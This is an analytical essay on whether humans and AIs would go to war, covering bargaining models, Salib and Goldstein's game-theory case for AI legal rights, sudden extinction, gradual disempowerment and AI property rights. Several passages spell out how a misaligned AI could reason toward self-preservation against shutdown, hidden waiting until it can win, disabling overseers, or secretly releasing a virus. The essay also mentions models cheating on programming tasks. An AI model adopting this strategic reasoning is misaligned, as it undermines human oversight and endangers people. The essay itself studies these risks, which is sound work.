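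Fearon is sceptical that coordination problems cause war. He thinks two states could easily solve a stag hunt by talking if coordination were their only problem. AIs can also talk to humans, and could propose to spare hospitals if humans spare a particular set of data centres. The exchange could work even though hospitals and data centres are not alike. Both sides would have to believe the proposal, though, and a surprise attack would leave no time to make it.

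A lack of limits on fighting is also a poor explanation of why a war would start. In the bargaining model, a war that both sides expect to become total has a high d, which widens the range of deals that both prefer to fighting. The lack of focal points could therefore make war between humans and AIs less likely but much worse if it happened.

### Promises that AIs could prove

The commitment problem depends on the stronger side always being able to break its word. This is true of human governments, whose intentions nobody can inspect, but perhaps not of software. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes commitments that may be available only to AIs. An AI could hand its negotiations to a program with fixed rules and let its opponent examine those rules. For example, the program might accept no less than half of a resource unless it can prove that the opponent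 would give in to a demand for everything. An AI could also train its successor to follow certain principles in negotiations, and others could check this with tools that analyse a model's inner workings.

Such a promise would remove the reason for war in the two-round example. If the AIs could prove that they and their successors would always leave humans at least 72% of the resource, peace would be worth 1.44 to humans, the same as attacking. Only the AIs are growing stronger, so only they would have to make a credible promise, and it wouldn't matter that humans can't open their own minds for inspection.

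DiGiovanni's model has two AIs with no secret information, so it doesn't show that humans could verify such a promise. To do so, we would need to understand AI systems much better than we do now and know that no unregistered copies exist. If we had the tools for this, we could probably also use them to find and correct unwanted goals. They would therefore be most useful if AIs had conflicting goals that humans could detect but not change.

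The power to make binding commitments can also cause wars. In DiGiovanni's model, bargaining fails if one AI irrevocably demands 50% of a resource while the other demands 70%. Each has a reason to commit early, so that the other has to adapt. An AI may even refuse to learn what its opponent has committed to, to show that threats won't influence it. If both do this, they can end up committed to a fight that neither wanted. Baliga and Sjöström describe the same danger between human governments, which sometimes send troops into disputed land to make retreat impossible.

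### Peace with a much stronger opponent

In the model, there is a deal both sides would accept for every value of p, including p = 1, where the AIs are certain to win. If war would destroy a tenth of the resource, the AIs would then accept any share of at least 90%. Humans expect nothing from a war, so they would accept whatever is left, which is at most 10% and close to nothing if the AIs make a final offer.

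The AIs would probably also lose less by going to war as their advantage grew, since an overwhelming victory needn't destroy much. If they would lose only a thousandth of the resource by fighting, they would give up at most a thousandth to avoid it. People might live well on a thousandth of a vastly larger economy, but they couldn't enforce the deal and could lose their share whenever the AIs found a better use for it.

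The bargaining model therefore gives a reason to expect peace between humans and AIs, but the terms could be as bad for humans as being left with only a few islands.

### Goldstein's remedies and their costs

Goldstein proposes measures against each of his three causes. To reduce disagreement about strength, he suggests better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AIs reach their decisions, war games, and AIs that analyse information as humans do. These are probably the cheapest of his proposals, and companies already have commercial reasons to do some of the work. The war games would have to be kept secret from the AIs they are about, because they would reveal human weaknesses. AIs that analyse information as humans do might share our overconfidence.

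He proposes preventing power shifts by limiting how fast AIs' abilities may grow and banning AIs from improving other AIs. These measures address the cause that seems most dangerous in the model. But they would also delay the benefits of more capable AIs, in medicine for example, and they require agreement between rival states, each of which would gain by cheating. If governments suddenly lifted a limit, the result could be the kind of jump in power that the limit was meant to prevent.

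Humans could create focal points by making AIs more like themselves. Goldstein suggests separating civilian from military AIs, giving AIs bodies, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers of equivalent value. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war might stay near its borders. But an AI state with its own power stations and factories would be much harder to defeat than programs that run on rented computers. Giving AIs territory would therefore shift a lot of power to them, and doing it all at once could start a war.

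Some of the other proposals conflict with one another. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, so that they struggle to act together against us. But a treaty needs somebody who can speak for the AIs and make them keep it, and AIs that can't organize a rebellion may have nobody who can do this. Another proposal is to bind AIs to existing countries through national loyalty and some legal rights, which would make a separate AI state less likely, but he also proposes founding such a state as a democracy.

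The case for democracy is that democracies almost never fight one another. Goldstein thinks AIs could either become citizens of existing democracies or govern themselves democratically. But all the evidence comes from states with human voters, who can't be restored from a backup if they die in a war. Existing democracies would also have to decide how many votes an AI gets if it can make a million copies of itself before an election. Humans could lose control of their governments legally and without a fight if each copy has a vote, but the AIs would have less reason to accept the result if the copies have none.

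## The prisoner's dilemma under present law

According to bargaining theory, humans and AIs have a reason to avoid war, because war destroys things they could have divided between them. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who applied the bargaining model to humans and AIs, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that present law stops the two sides from acting on that reason. Their *Virginia Law Review* article is the clearest statement of the view that conflict is the default. They describe humans and AIs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma and propose a change in the law that might get them out of it.

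### Why ownership could lead to conflict

The argument concerns the kind of AI that Goldstein assumed in his bargaining model, which has goals that conflict with those of humans, reasons strategically and is moderately powerful. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight.

The law treats an AI as property. Its owner may copy, restrict, retrain or delete it, and the courts and police protect that right. AI companies also have a commercial reason to use this power. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't pursue its own goals in its spare time or pay for its own computers, because the company owns all its time and earnings.

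An AI that reasons strategically will expect to be replaced, after which it can't achieve its goals. It therefore has a reason to disable anyone who could shut it down, including governments that would come to the company's aid. A shutdown benefits the company but exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation. Laws that punish AIs for bad behaviour would not deter the AI, because it already expects to be deleted.

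Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1000, AIs 1000 | Humans 5000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5000 | Humans 3000, AIs 3000 |

Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get a payoff of 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. If the AIs attack, humans get 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. The AIs face the same payoffs. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have got by ignoring each other.

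Four assumptions lie behind the numbers:

- A successful attack is valuable, because the attacker can use resources that the other side would have consumed.
- Attacks are costly. They use up weapons, destroy things and may fail.
- Attackers have the advantage, so it is better to attack than only to defend.
- Two attacks destroy more than one does. The payoffs add up to 6000 in peace, 5000 after a single attack and 2000 after two.

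### How easily the result changes

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the four assumptions don't fully determine it. They imply that a lone attack is profitable, but not that it is more profitable than peace. A lone attacker takes whatever survives, while peace gives each side half of everything, so a lone attack beats peace only if it destroys less than half of the total. In the matrix it destroys a sixth.

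Suppose instead that it would destroy slightly more than half and leave the attacker 2900. Each side now prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do, which makes the game a stag hunt, like the choice between limited and total war. But the peaceful equilibrium is fragile. If a side thinks the other will ignore it with probability q, ignoring is worth 3000q and attacking is worth 2900q + 1000(1 − q). Ignoring is better only if q is at least 1000/1100, or about 91%, so a side that is 85% sure of the other's peaceful intentions should still attack. If a lone attack left the attacker only 2000, a side would need to be just 50% sure of those intentions to choose peace.

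If mutual attack is worse than surrender, the game becomes what game theorists call *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that losing without a fight is still worth 0 to either side, but a war that ruins the planet is worth −2000 to both. A side that expects an attack would then rather give in. In two of the game's equilibria, one side attacks and the other gives in, so the result is a takeover by AIs or a successful shutdown by humans. In a third, each side attacks at random half the time, hoping that the other will yield, so they fight a quarter of the time.

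Salib and Goldstein accept that a stag hunt or chicken might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest of the three games to resolve. That difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy, but it doesn't make it more likely to be the game that humans and AIs will play.

Mutual attack in the prisoner's dilemma need not be a war, in the sense of sustained fighting. If a company tries to shut down an AI and the AI tries to disable the company's systems, both have attacked, but the struggle could be over in an afternoon. The model also assumes that both sides choose at the same moment. In practice one would probably move first, and a successful surprise attack would end the conflict. The model therefore shows that two sides with conflicting goals could also have good reason to attack each other, but it does not show that a war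 would follow.

### Why repetition doesn't restore peace

Two parties who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can often cooperate. Suppose humans and AIs played the game every year, and each side planned to ignore the other until it was attacked, then to attack every year afterwards. A side that broke the peace would gain an extra 2000 in the first year but lose 2000 in every later year, when it would get 1000 instead of 3000. Both sides would keep the peace as long as they valued next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

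Fear of retaliation keeps the peace in the repeated game only if the victim survives to retaliate. An AI that killed one executive to avoid a shutdown would soon face retaliation from a government. That threat gives an AI that attacks at all a reason to make the attack large enough to disable everyone who might respond.

Patience on both sides doesn't help either. The winner of a war keeps what it has won, so the gains from an attack continue year after year, just as the gains from peace do. If we spread the payoffs of 3000 for peace and 5000 for an attack over a hundred years, peace is worth 30 a year to each side and sole possession of everything is worth 50 a year, which is more however long the future lasts.

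Deterrence could still work if the losing side could retaliate after its defeat, as nuclear powers can. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose. This would hurt AIs more than people, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. To deter AIs in the original game, the system would have to reduce their payoff for attacking peaceful humans from 5000 to below 3000, and they would have to believe that they couldn't disable it first. Humans would still be tempted to attack.

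### Why a right not to be deleted is fragile

If the owner's power to delete an AI causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to take that power away. Suppose the law forbids people to delete an AI or change its goals needlessly, but still allows owners to make it work for them all the time. Humans can now exploit AIs or ignore them, and AIs can attack or obey:

| | AIs attack | AIs obey |
|---|---|---|
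| **Humans exploit AIs** | Humans 1000, AIs 1000 | Humans 3500, AIs 1500 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5000 | Humans 3000, AIs 3000 |

Exploiting the AIs is now the best choice for humans, whatever the AIs do. The AIs do better by obeying than by attacking people who exploit them, so there is no war. This peace depends on the exploitation, because if humans left the AIs alone, the AIs could get a payoff of 5000 by attacking and only 3000 by remaining peaceful.

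In this example, the right moves 1500 of the original 5000 from humans to AIs. The AIs must receive more than 1000, or they would rather attack. Humans must keep more than 3000, or they would rather stop exploiting the AIs, which would then attack. Both conditions can hold only if a lone attack was worth more than 4000 without the right. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lone attack worth 3999. The game without rights is still a prisoner's dilemma, but any transfer above 1000 leaves humans with less than 2999, so no version of the right can secure peace. Nobody knows whether the real payoffs would be above or below this threshold.

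The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Everything it gives them is taken from their owners, so owners would always have a motive to get it repealed. Fear of the AIs' growing power would add another motive, as in the commitment problem that can lead a declining side to attack. AIs that expect a repeal would face the original prisoner's dilemma again.

### How contracts could make peace more valuable

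Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the basic rights in private law that companies already have. AIs could make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the winner could abolish the court meant to enforce it. But courts could enforce billions of ordinary deals. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

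Without a court, each deal is a small prisoner's dilemma. Both sides get 3 if both keep their word and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, each gets 2 after legal costs. Each side then does better by keeping its word, whatever the other side does.

Contracts would be of little use to AIs without the rights to own property and to sue for harm. If an AI couldn't own property, its owner could take whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue for harm, people could make it "offers" that were really threats of deletion. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants for their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, because the Inquisition might imprison their debtors and leave the debts unpaid.

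Each completed deal is worth 3 to both sides, so 1,667 deals are worth 5001, slightly more than a successful attack. The larger game then looks like this:

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1000, AIs 1000 | Humans 5000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AIs 5000 | More than 5000 each |

The new rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Attacking is no longer the best response to whatever the other side does, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack still gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

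The safety of this peace depends on the total value of trade:

| Value of trade to each side | How sure a side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5001 | 99.9% |
| 6000 | 50% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade should be the outcome because it is *risk-dominant*, meaning it does better than attacking against an opponent who is equally likely to trade or attack. By their numbers, this is true only if trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 deals instead of 1,667. In the three-round example in their appendix, trading and attacking tie on this test.

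Law could also help the two sides trust each other. Humans could grant the rights while AIs are still weak enough to control, giving up labour they could have had for free. That sacrifice would give AIs some reason to believe that humans have peaceful intentions.

One problem with counting deals until they add up to more than 5000 is that people and AIs may care less about later gains than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even infinitely many deals are worth only 3/0.001 = 3000. If gains lose 5% of their value a year, daily deals are worth about 22,000 in total, but weekly deals only about 3,200.

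The other problem is more serious. In the game, the value of trade grows with every deal while the value of an attack stays at 5000, even though AIs that won a war could also go on investing and making discoveries. In the yearly version, the winner has 50 a year and peace without trade is worth 30, so trade must add more than 20 a year to each side's income to remove the temptation to attack. Trade worth 10 a year would not be enough, even if it lasted a thousand years. The AIs' choice depends on whether trading with humans is worth more than taking everything that humans use.

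Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. One review found that about twice as many studies link trade with peace as find the opposite. In all these cases, both sides were people with something useful to offer each other, but superhuman AIs may have little use for what humans can offer.

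### Whether AIs would need human workers

AIs might at first trade with humans for resources, such as land or computers. That trade would end once the AIs had acquired the resources, so a lasting peace would need human labour to stay valuable. For a while, people may still be better than machines at some jobs, especially those that require skilled hands. Salib and Goldstein expect machines to eventually outperform people at all of them.

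They argue that trade could continue even then, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster at both jobs but still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, even if its robots would do the job better, because that would leave more of its computing power for finding primes.

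This works only if human workers don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it can pay people in food, electricity or vaccines, since people don't need AI chips to live. But if it is short of energy, every worker uses some of the energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong reason to take over the world's power stations and let people starve.

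They add that a more powerful AI wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous in this respect. It might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips instead of energy, and its time would become more valuable as its abilities grew. This is possible, but an AI could become strong enough to defeat humanity years before it finished its first reactor.

Comparative advantage explains why an AI would rather trade with humans than live beside them without trading, but it doesn't show that the AI would gain more from trade than from conquest. Suppose human workers save an AI 1% of its computing power, but human farms and cities occupy land and use electricity that would let it expand by 10%. The AI would benefit from hiring people if it had to share the planet with them, but it would gain more by getting rid of them.

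People would also have to find new work quickly. Salib and Goldstein think that people would learn from prices and job offers which skills AIs still wanted to buy, and that AIs might pay for technology that made human workers more useful. But a skill might lose its value within a few years instead of a few decades. Many workers struggled to adapt when jobs moved from the United States to China in the early 2000s.

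### One humanity and one AI

The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein reply that classic models of war treat whole countries this way. They also think that millions of copies of one AI might act as a single player if the copies had the same goals and could coordinate, and that the first AGI might discourage investors from funding a second. This reply works better for AIs than for humans, because Salib and Goldstein's account of why people would attack begins with a company's decision to replace its product, and companies don't have the same interests as humanity.

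Suppose the human player is a single company, and its AI still depends on the company's engineers and data centres. The AI would lose much of this support if it attacked the company, so a lone attack is worth only 2000 to it. The company would fall behind its competitors if it shut the AI down, so a lone attack is worth only 2500 to the company. If peace is still worth 3000 to each and mutual attack 1000, this is a stag hunt even under present law. The AI should keep the peace if it is at least 50% sure that the company will, and the company should do so if it is at least 67% sure that the AI will.

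The AI may not stay so dependent. Once it has other computers and other people to maintain them, a lone attack could be worth 5000 to it again. Attacking is then its best choice whatever the company does. The company would still prefer peace and has reason to attack only if the AI does, but it has to expect an attack, so it attacks too.

Third parties can make an attack less attractive. If a lone attacker has a 50% chance of losing everything to an opportunistic third party, such as a foreign government or another AI, an attack otherwise worth 5000 is worth 2500 on average, which is less than peace. But third parties can also make conflict more likely. Salib and Goldstein mention that an AI might escape to a competitor of its owner in return for some resources or freedom. The prospect of such protection could make the AI bolder and lead its owner to shut it down sooner.

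Real players also have options between attacking and ignoring each other. A government could give an AI more computing power in small steps while ensuring that only humans make essential repairs. The AI could make itself so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. If both expected to gain more from these arrangements than from an attack, they might avoid war, but humans could still end up disempowered.

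### Whether rights would make AIs too strong

An AI with money can buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that this risk matters only for moderately powerful AIs. Weak AIs would remain under control even if they had rights, and overwhelmingly strong ones could ignore any law. They consider conflict with moderately powerful AIs practically certain unless the law changes, so rights can only prevent or delay it. They admit that a delay could be dangerous, because an AI might use its earnings to become overwhelmingly strong, and humans would then lose a war that they might have won earlier.

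This reply assumes that the original game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of war without rights is only 20%, perhaps because people usually shut dangerous AIs down in time, then rights that made AIs harder to shut down could make war more likely. The case for these rights is therefore much stronger if conflict is the default than if it isn't.

To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Fines would work because an AI with property has something to lose. The size of a fine would depend on how much the violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, to copy themselves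 or to improve themselves. They take no firm position on voting rights, and point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in countries where they have no political rights.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs the basic rights too early than too late. One objection is that society might find it very hard to take the rights back. They answer that people would unite to withdraw them if AIs tried to seize power and failed. But if humans can withdraw the rights whenever they are frightened, AIs can't fully rely on them, which was also part of the problem with a right not to be deleted. Unlike revoking that right, withdrawing the basic rights would also lose humans the benefits of trade. Whether that would stop a frightened government depends on how large those benefits are and how far ahead the government looks.

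No such right would restrain an AI that could win easily and had no use for trade. Salib and Goldstein think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, with cheap weapons that killed people before they could respond and left everything else intact. Without such weapons, an AI would have to consider what it would lose by fighting, but it could still prefer war. Suppose the world is worth 6000, war would destroy a tenth of that, and the AI has a 95% chance of winning. War is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 6000 = 5130 to the AI, so it would prefer peace only if peace were worth more than that. An AI with those odds would be far from all-powerful, but the war might still be short.

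## Arguments that humans could lose, or live in peace, without a war

An AI with a 95% chance of winning might defeat humanity in a few days, which would be a catastrophe but hardly a war. Many people who expect AI to go badly therefore don't expect sustained fighting. Some optimists don't expect it either, because they think humans and AIs will share goals, or at least live under the same laws.

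### Extinction without a fight

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose conclusion is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Arguments of this kind accept that goals would conflict but deny the second part of the claim, that humans and AIs would have comparable power for some time.

The reasoning starts from how hard it is to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend. An AI with slightly different goals can nearly always pursue them better with more energy and materials, some of which people use. People might also switch it off or build a rival. The forum post *on owning galaxies* adds that human life depends on many specific conditions, and that hardly any goals a superintelligence might have would preserve them all. Extinction would then be a side effect, for example of the AI using all our farmland for solar panels.

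An AI that is growing stronger also has a reason to wait until nobody can fight back. Suppose it would have a 60% chance of winning a war today and a 99% chance in three years, but its makers might replace it before then. If the chance of replacement in any one year is h, waiting is better when 0.99 × (1 − h)³ is greater than 0.60, so h must be below about 15%. An AI that estimates a lower risk than this will cooperate until nobody can resist it, and the people it defeats may never learn that there was a conflict.

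However, AI companies now replace their leading models within months, so h may be close to 1. An AI in that position should act early, unless it expects its successor to share its goals. Early attempts by weak AIs would probably fail and would warn people, which makes a perfect surprise less certain, although neither a failed escape nor a successful massacre would be a war.

The best reply to the pessimists is that killing everyone is hard, because people live in many places and in very different circumstances. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a full argument for extinction through a catastrophe has to show that an AI causes serious damage, that the damage spreads across the world, that nobody stops it, and that no group of survivors can adapt afterwards. Showing that an AI excels at intellectual tasks doesn't establish any of these steps.

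If this reply is right, war is more likely, because an AI that killed half of humanity would still have to deal with the other half. A failed attempt at extermination is one of the more plausible ways for a long war to start. Pessimists have to assume that the AI would foresee this and wait until it could kill everyone.

Another reply, from a reader of *on owning galaxies*, is that a misaligned AI's goal need not be unlimited expansion. Once it had spread into space, an AI that cared even slightly about people could keep them alive with little sacrifice, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. The dangerous time would be before then, when everything the AI can use is on this planet.

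### Losing control one step at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose all influence even if no AI tried to seize power. They accept that what an AI-run society produces would diverge from what people want. They argue against the third part of the claim, that the two sides would fight, because each step towards the loss benefits whoever takes it.

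They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less visibly, because these systems need human work. Labour has received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. People can buy coffee because they earn money from work that somebody needs. If AI does the work, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to supply what workers want.

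Economic and political pressures could shift power from humans to AI without a war. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that lets its AI decide. Copying a trained AI takes only computing power, while educating a human expert takes years. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but face few such costs for AI. Students who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, so fewer humans can do the work. AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying, and a state that lives on taxes from those profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

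Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. Suppose people control 90% of an economy and AIs control 10%. The human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 20%. After twenty years, people are about 80% richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to 30%. Nobody has become poorer, so it is hard to say when anyone should have rebelled. In the more severe result, absolute disempowerment, AIs bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

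Humans may start to lose to machines even while they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that humans will first compete with teams of humans and AIs. If these teams are more efficient but their work no longer reflects the values their human members would have expressed alone, competition will spread work that nobody quite intended.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. AIs might actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or make the decisions that shape the future (disenfranchisement). Domination gives people an obvious opponent, but the other two may not, and they are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

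The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is a forum post that accepts that people would stop earning wages. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to the humans who own the AIs and other capital. If AIs do earn wages, cheap copying may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that. Most people might still lose their influence, but a small group of owners and officials would gain enormous influence. A few dozen leaders with honest AI advisers seem to have little reason to keep competing until they have all lost control. The post's rough guess is that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

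This is a strong objection if the advisers are honest. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that owners would stay in control by default, even if humans owned everything at the start. Owners who can't follow what their AIs are doing have to trust them. If AI managers diverted 2% of their owners' wealth each year, half of it would be gone after about 35 years. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a version of disempowerment that its author finds more convincing, in which people come to prefer AIs that flatter them, adopt beliefs that excuse handing over still more control, and increasingly outnumber those who insist on truthful AIs.

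In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would submit so quietly. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, although people in real societies notice what is happening and organize against it. They also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity". He thinks the most serious disruption may come from that expectation as well as from the technology.

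That is a good reason to doubt that humans would lose control smoothly, but it supports the claim that humans and machines will probably fight less than it seems to. Most of the fighting would be between humans, as in Simon's "mad-mankind" scenario, because people who resist automation would be opposing the companies and governments that profit from it.

### AIs that want what people want

The simplest optimistic argument is that human and machine goals would not conflict. Barnett argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that aligning AI may be fairly easy because judging work is usually easier than doing it. People could judge the behaviour of an AI slightly smarter than themselves and reward it for behaving well during training. They could then use that AI to judge a smarter one, and so on. Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, pointed to the apparently ethical behaviour of GPT-4, which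 OpenAI released in 2023.

A reader replied that, by this reasoning, the much weaker GPT-2 should have been able to supervise GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. Researchers had tried such chains and found that they helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. A chain might still work if every AI in it were honest enough to ask what people would want if they knew more, but then most of the problem would already be solved.

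Companies also write down how they want their AIs to behave. In the discussion under *on owning galaxies*, one reader hoped that future AIs would follow these documents the way a good remote worker would, serving customers and obeying the law. Another replied that models that cheat on programming tasks clearly haven't absorbed the rules. A third thought the cheating was a narrower fault, because training had rewarded it. They disagreed about whether an AI that behaves well in ordinary work would still behave well if it could take over, which can't be settled by observing it in ordinary work.

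Companies already have a commercial reason to make their AIs obedient. If their commercial efforts are enough to achieve this, the fourth part of the claim, that war comes by default, is also false. But obedient AIs may still fight a terrible war on behalf of humans, because AIs that want exactly what two hostile governments want will inherit the hostility.

### Why there might not be two sides

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why a war would have humans on one side and AIs on the other. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He expects coalitions that include both humans and AIs, because AIs will have different abilities and will spend a long time working with people. His argument allows for wars but contradicts the third part of the claim, because the wars would not be between humans and AIs as such.

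A general uprising would also be hard to organize. Suppose it needs ten AI systems, each with a 10% chance of reporting the plan to humans. If they decide independently, the probability that the plan stays secret is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten are copies of one model and always decide alike, the probability is 90%. This argument is therefore much stronger if there are many kinds of AI than if a single model runs everywhere.

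Some researchers expect AIs to overcome such problems by proving to one another that they will keep their promises. Assadi is sceptical because today's AIs can't fully inspect even their own workings. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a flaw in it. Assadi expects AIs to cooperate better than people do, but not so well that they act as a single agent.

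A better objection is that all AIs have some things in common. None can catch a disease or starve, and under present law all are somebody's property. Assadi himself thinks denying rights to all AIs would give them a common cause, as slavery did for slaves. The law may therefore divide humans and AIs into two sides that would not otherwise exist, which is close to what Salib and Goldstein fear.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

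The last optimistic argument is that AIs would not take what humans own, even though their goals conflict with ours and they may become far stronger. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares a future among robots to retirement in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to offer and cares more about whether the inhabitants respect property than about their values. He thinks humans could live comfortably on their savings if robots settle disputes with us under the same law they use among themselves.

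In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett gives a reason why AIs of roughly human ability might keep humans under that law. An AI that wants only paperclips could steal them, but it would risk being deactivated and getting none. If the law let it earn money, it could buy them safely.

One reader compared this to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. Whatever the law allows, an AI may gain by secretly breaking it. The reader imagined an AI that could double its wealth if certain people fell ill and died, with a 40% chance of getting caught after releasing a virus. If it loses everything when caught, its expected wealth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it had, so an AI that cared only about expected wealth would take the risk. Barnett had cited Fearon's model of bargaining, but an AI that secretly releases a virus isn't bargaining. If it did bargain, it would be demanding money for not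 releasing the virus, and could demand more the next day.

The possibility of a secret attack defeats the claim that a right to own property would make most AIs safe, whatever their goals. It is a weaker argument that war is likely, because people would have no enemy to fight until they discovered who had attacked them. Better detection would help, because a secret attack stops being worthwhile for an AI once the chance of getting caught reaches 50%.

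Unlike the argument from trade, Assadi's reason for AIs to respect human property would apply even if human labour had become worthless. He asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, when they could amend the constitution to allow it or easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because a seizure would make every other owner wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to seize ours.

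The risk needed to deter AIs from taking human property depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own 5 units of wealth for every 100 that AIs own. If the AIs share out the human property, each becomes 5% richer. An AI loses on average if this creates more than about a 4.8% chance that it later loses everything, because 1.05 × 0.952 is roughly 1. If humans own as much as the AIs do, the AIs double their wealth by taking it, and the risk has to exceed 50% to deter them. On these assumptions, the law protects people best when they own relatively little, so it fits well with a future in which they are safe but unimportant.

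In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan objected that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that AI progress will eventually make every AI useless too, so each has a reason to protect the property of the obsolete. He added that if upgrades could keep an old AI useful, they might do the same for humans. Filan answered that an AI is easier to inspect and modify than a brain. If he is right, AIs may not expect to end up in our position.

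*on owning galaxies* suggests that AIs might respect one another's property, because that takes fewer resources than war, but not respect humans' property. They might also persuade people to sign away everything they own, which would be legal. Assadi thinks a line between AIs and humans would be hard to draw once the two had spent decades in the same companies and markets. That seems plausible for a mixed economy of many AIs, but people could still lose everything through bad contracts even if property law held.

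Assadi's and Barnett's proposals also require a deliberate change in the law, since AIs can't own property now. They are therefore among the plans that the "unless" in the conflict claim allows for, and do not show that peace is the default. Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he expects AIs to campaign for legal rights instead of using force. He also expects governments to regulate AI heavily without special effort, because he thinks they overregulate most technologies. If he is right about both, the fourth part of the claim is probably false. A reader replied that governments regulate synthetic biology too little.

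### How long power would stay comparable

The arguments in this section can't all be right, because they depend on AI advancing at different speeds. Sudden extinction requires one AI to get far ahead of everyone else quickly, while gradual disempowerment, mixed coalitions and stable property law all need time. Assadi admits that an AI able to kill everyone by itself and build advanced technology within days would have no practical reason to respect anybody's property.

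He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion through better software alone at 5–10%. His estimate depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, more efficient software lets them do more research. With r = 2, each doubling of total effort takes half as long as the one before, and progress explodes. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down.

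Estimates of r differ widely. Research on crop yields typically gives values below 1, while some estimates for semiconductors lie between 2.5 and 5. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r has exceeded 1 in recent AI research. He expects it to be lower during an explosion, because recent progress has also relied on more chips and data from outside, and neither could grow fast enough. Chan and colleagues, whose historical estimates favour acceleration, are less confident that such bottlenecks would hold. Assadi's figure of 5–10%, which he offers as a personal judgement, therefore seems low.

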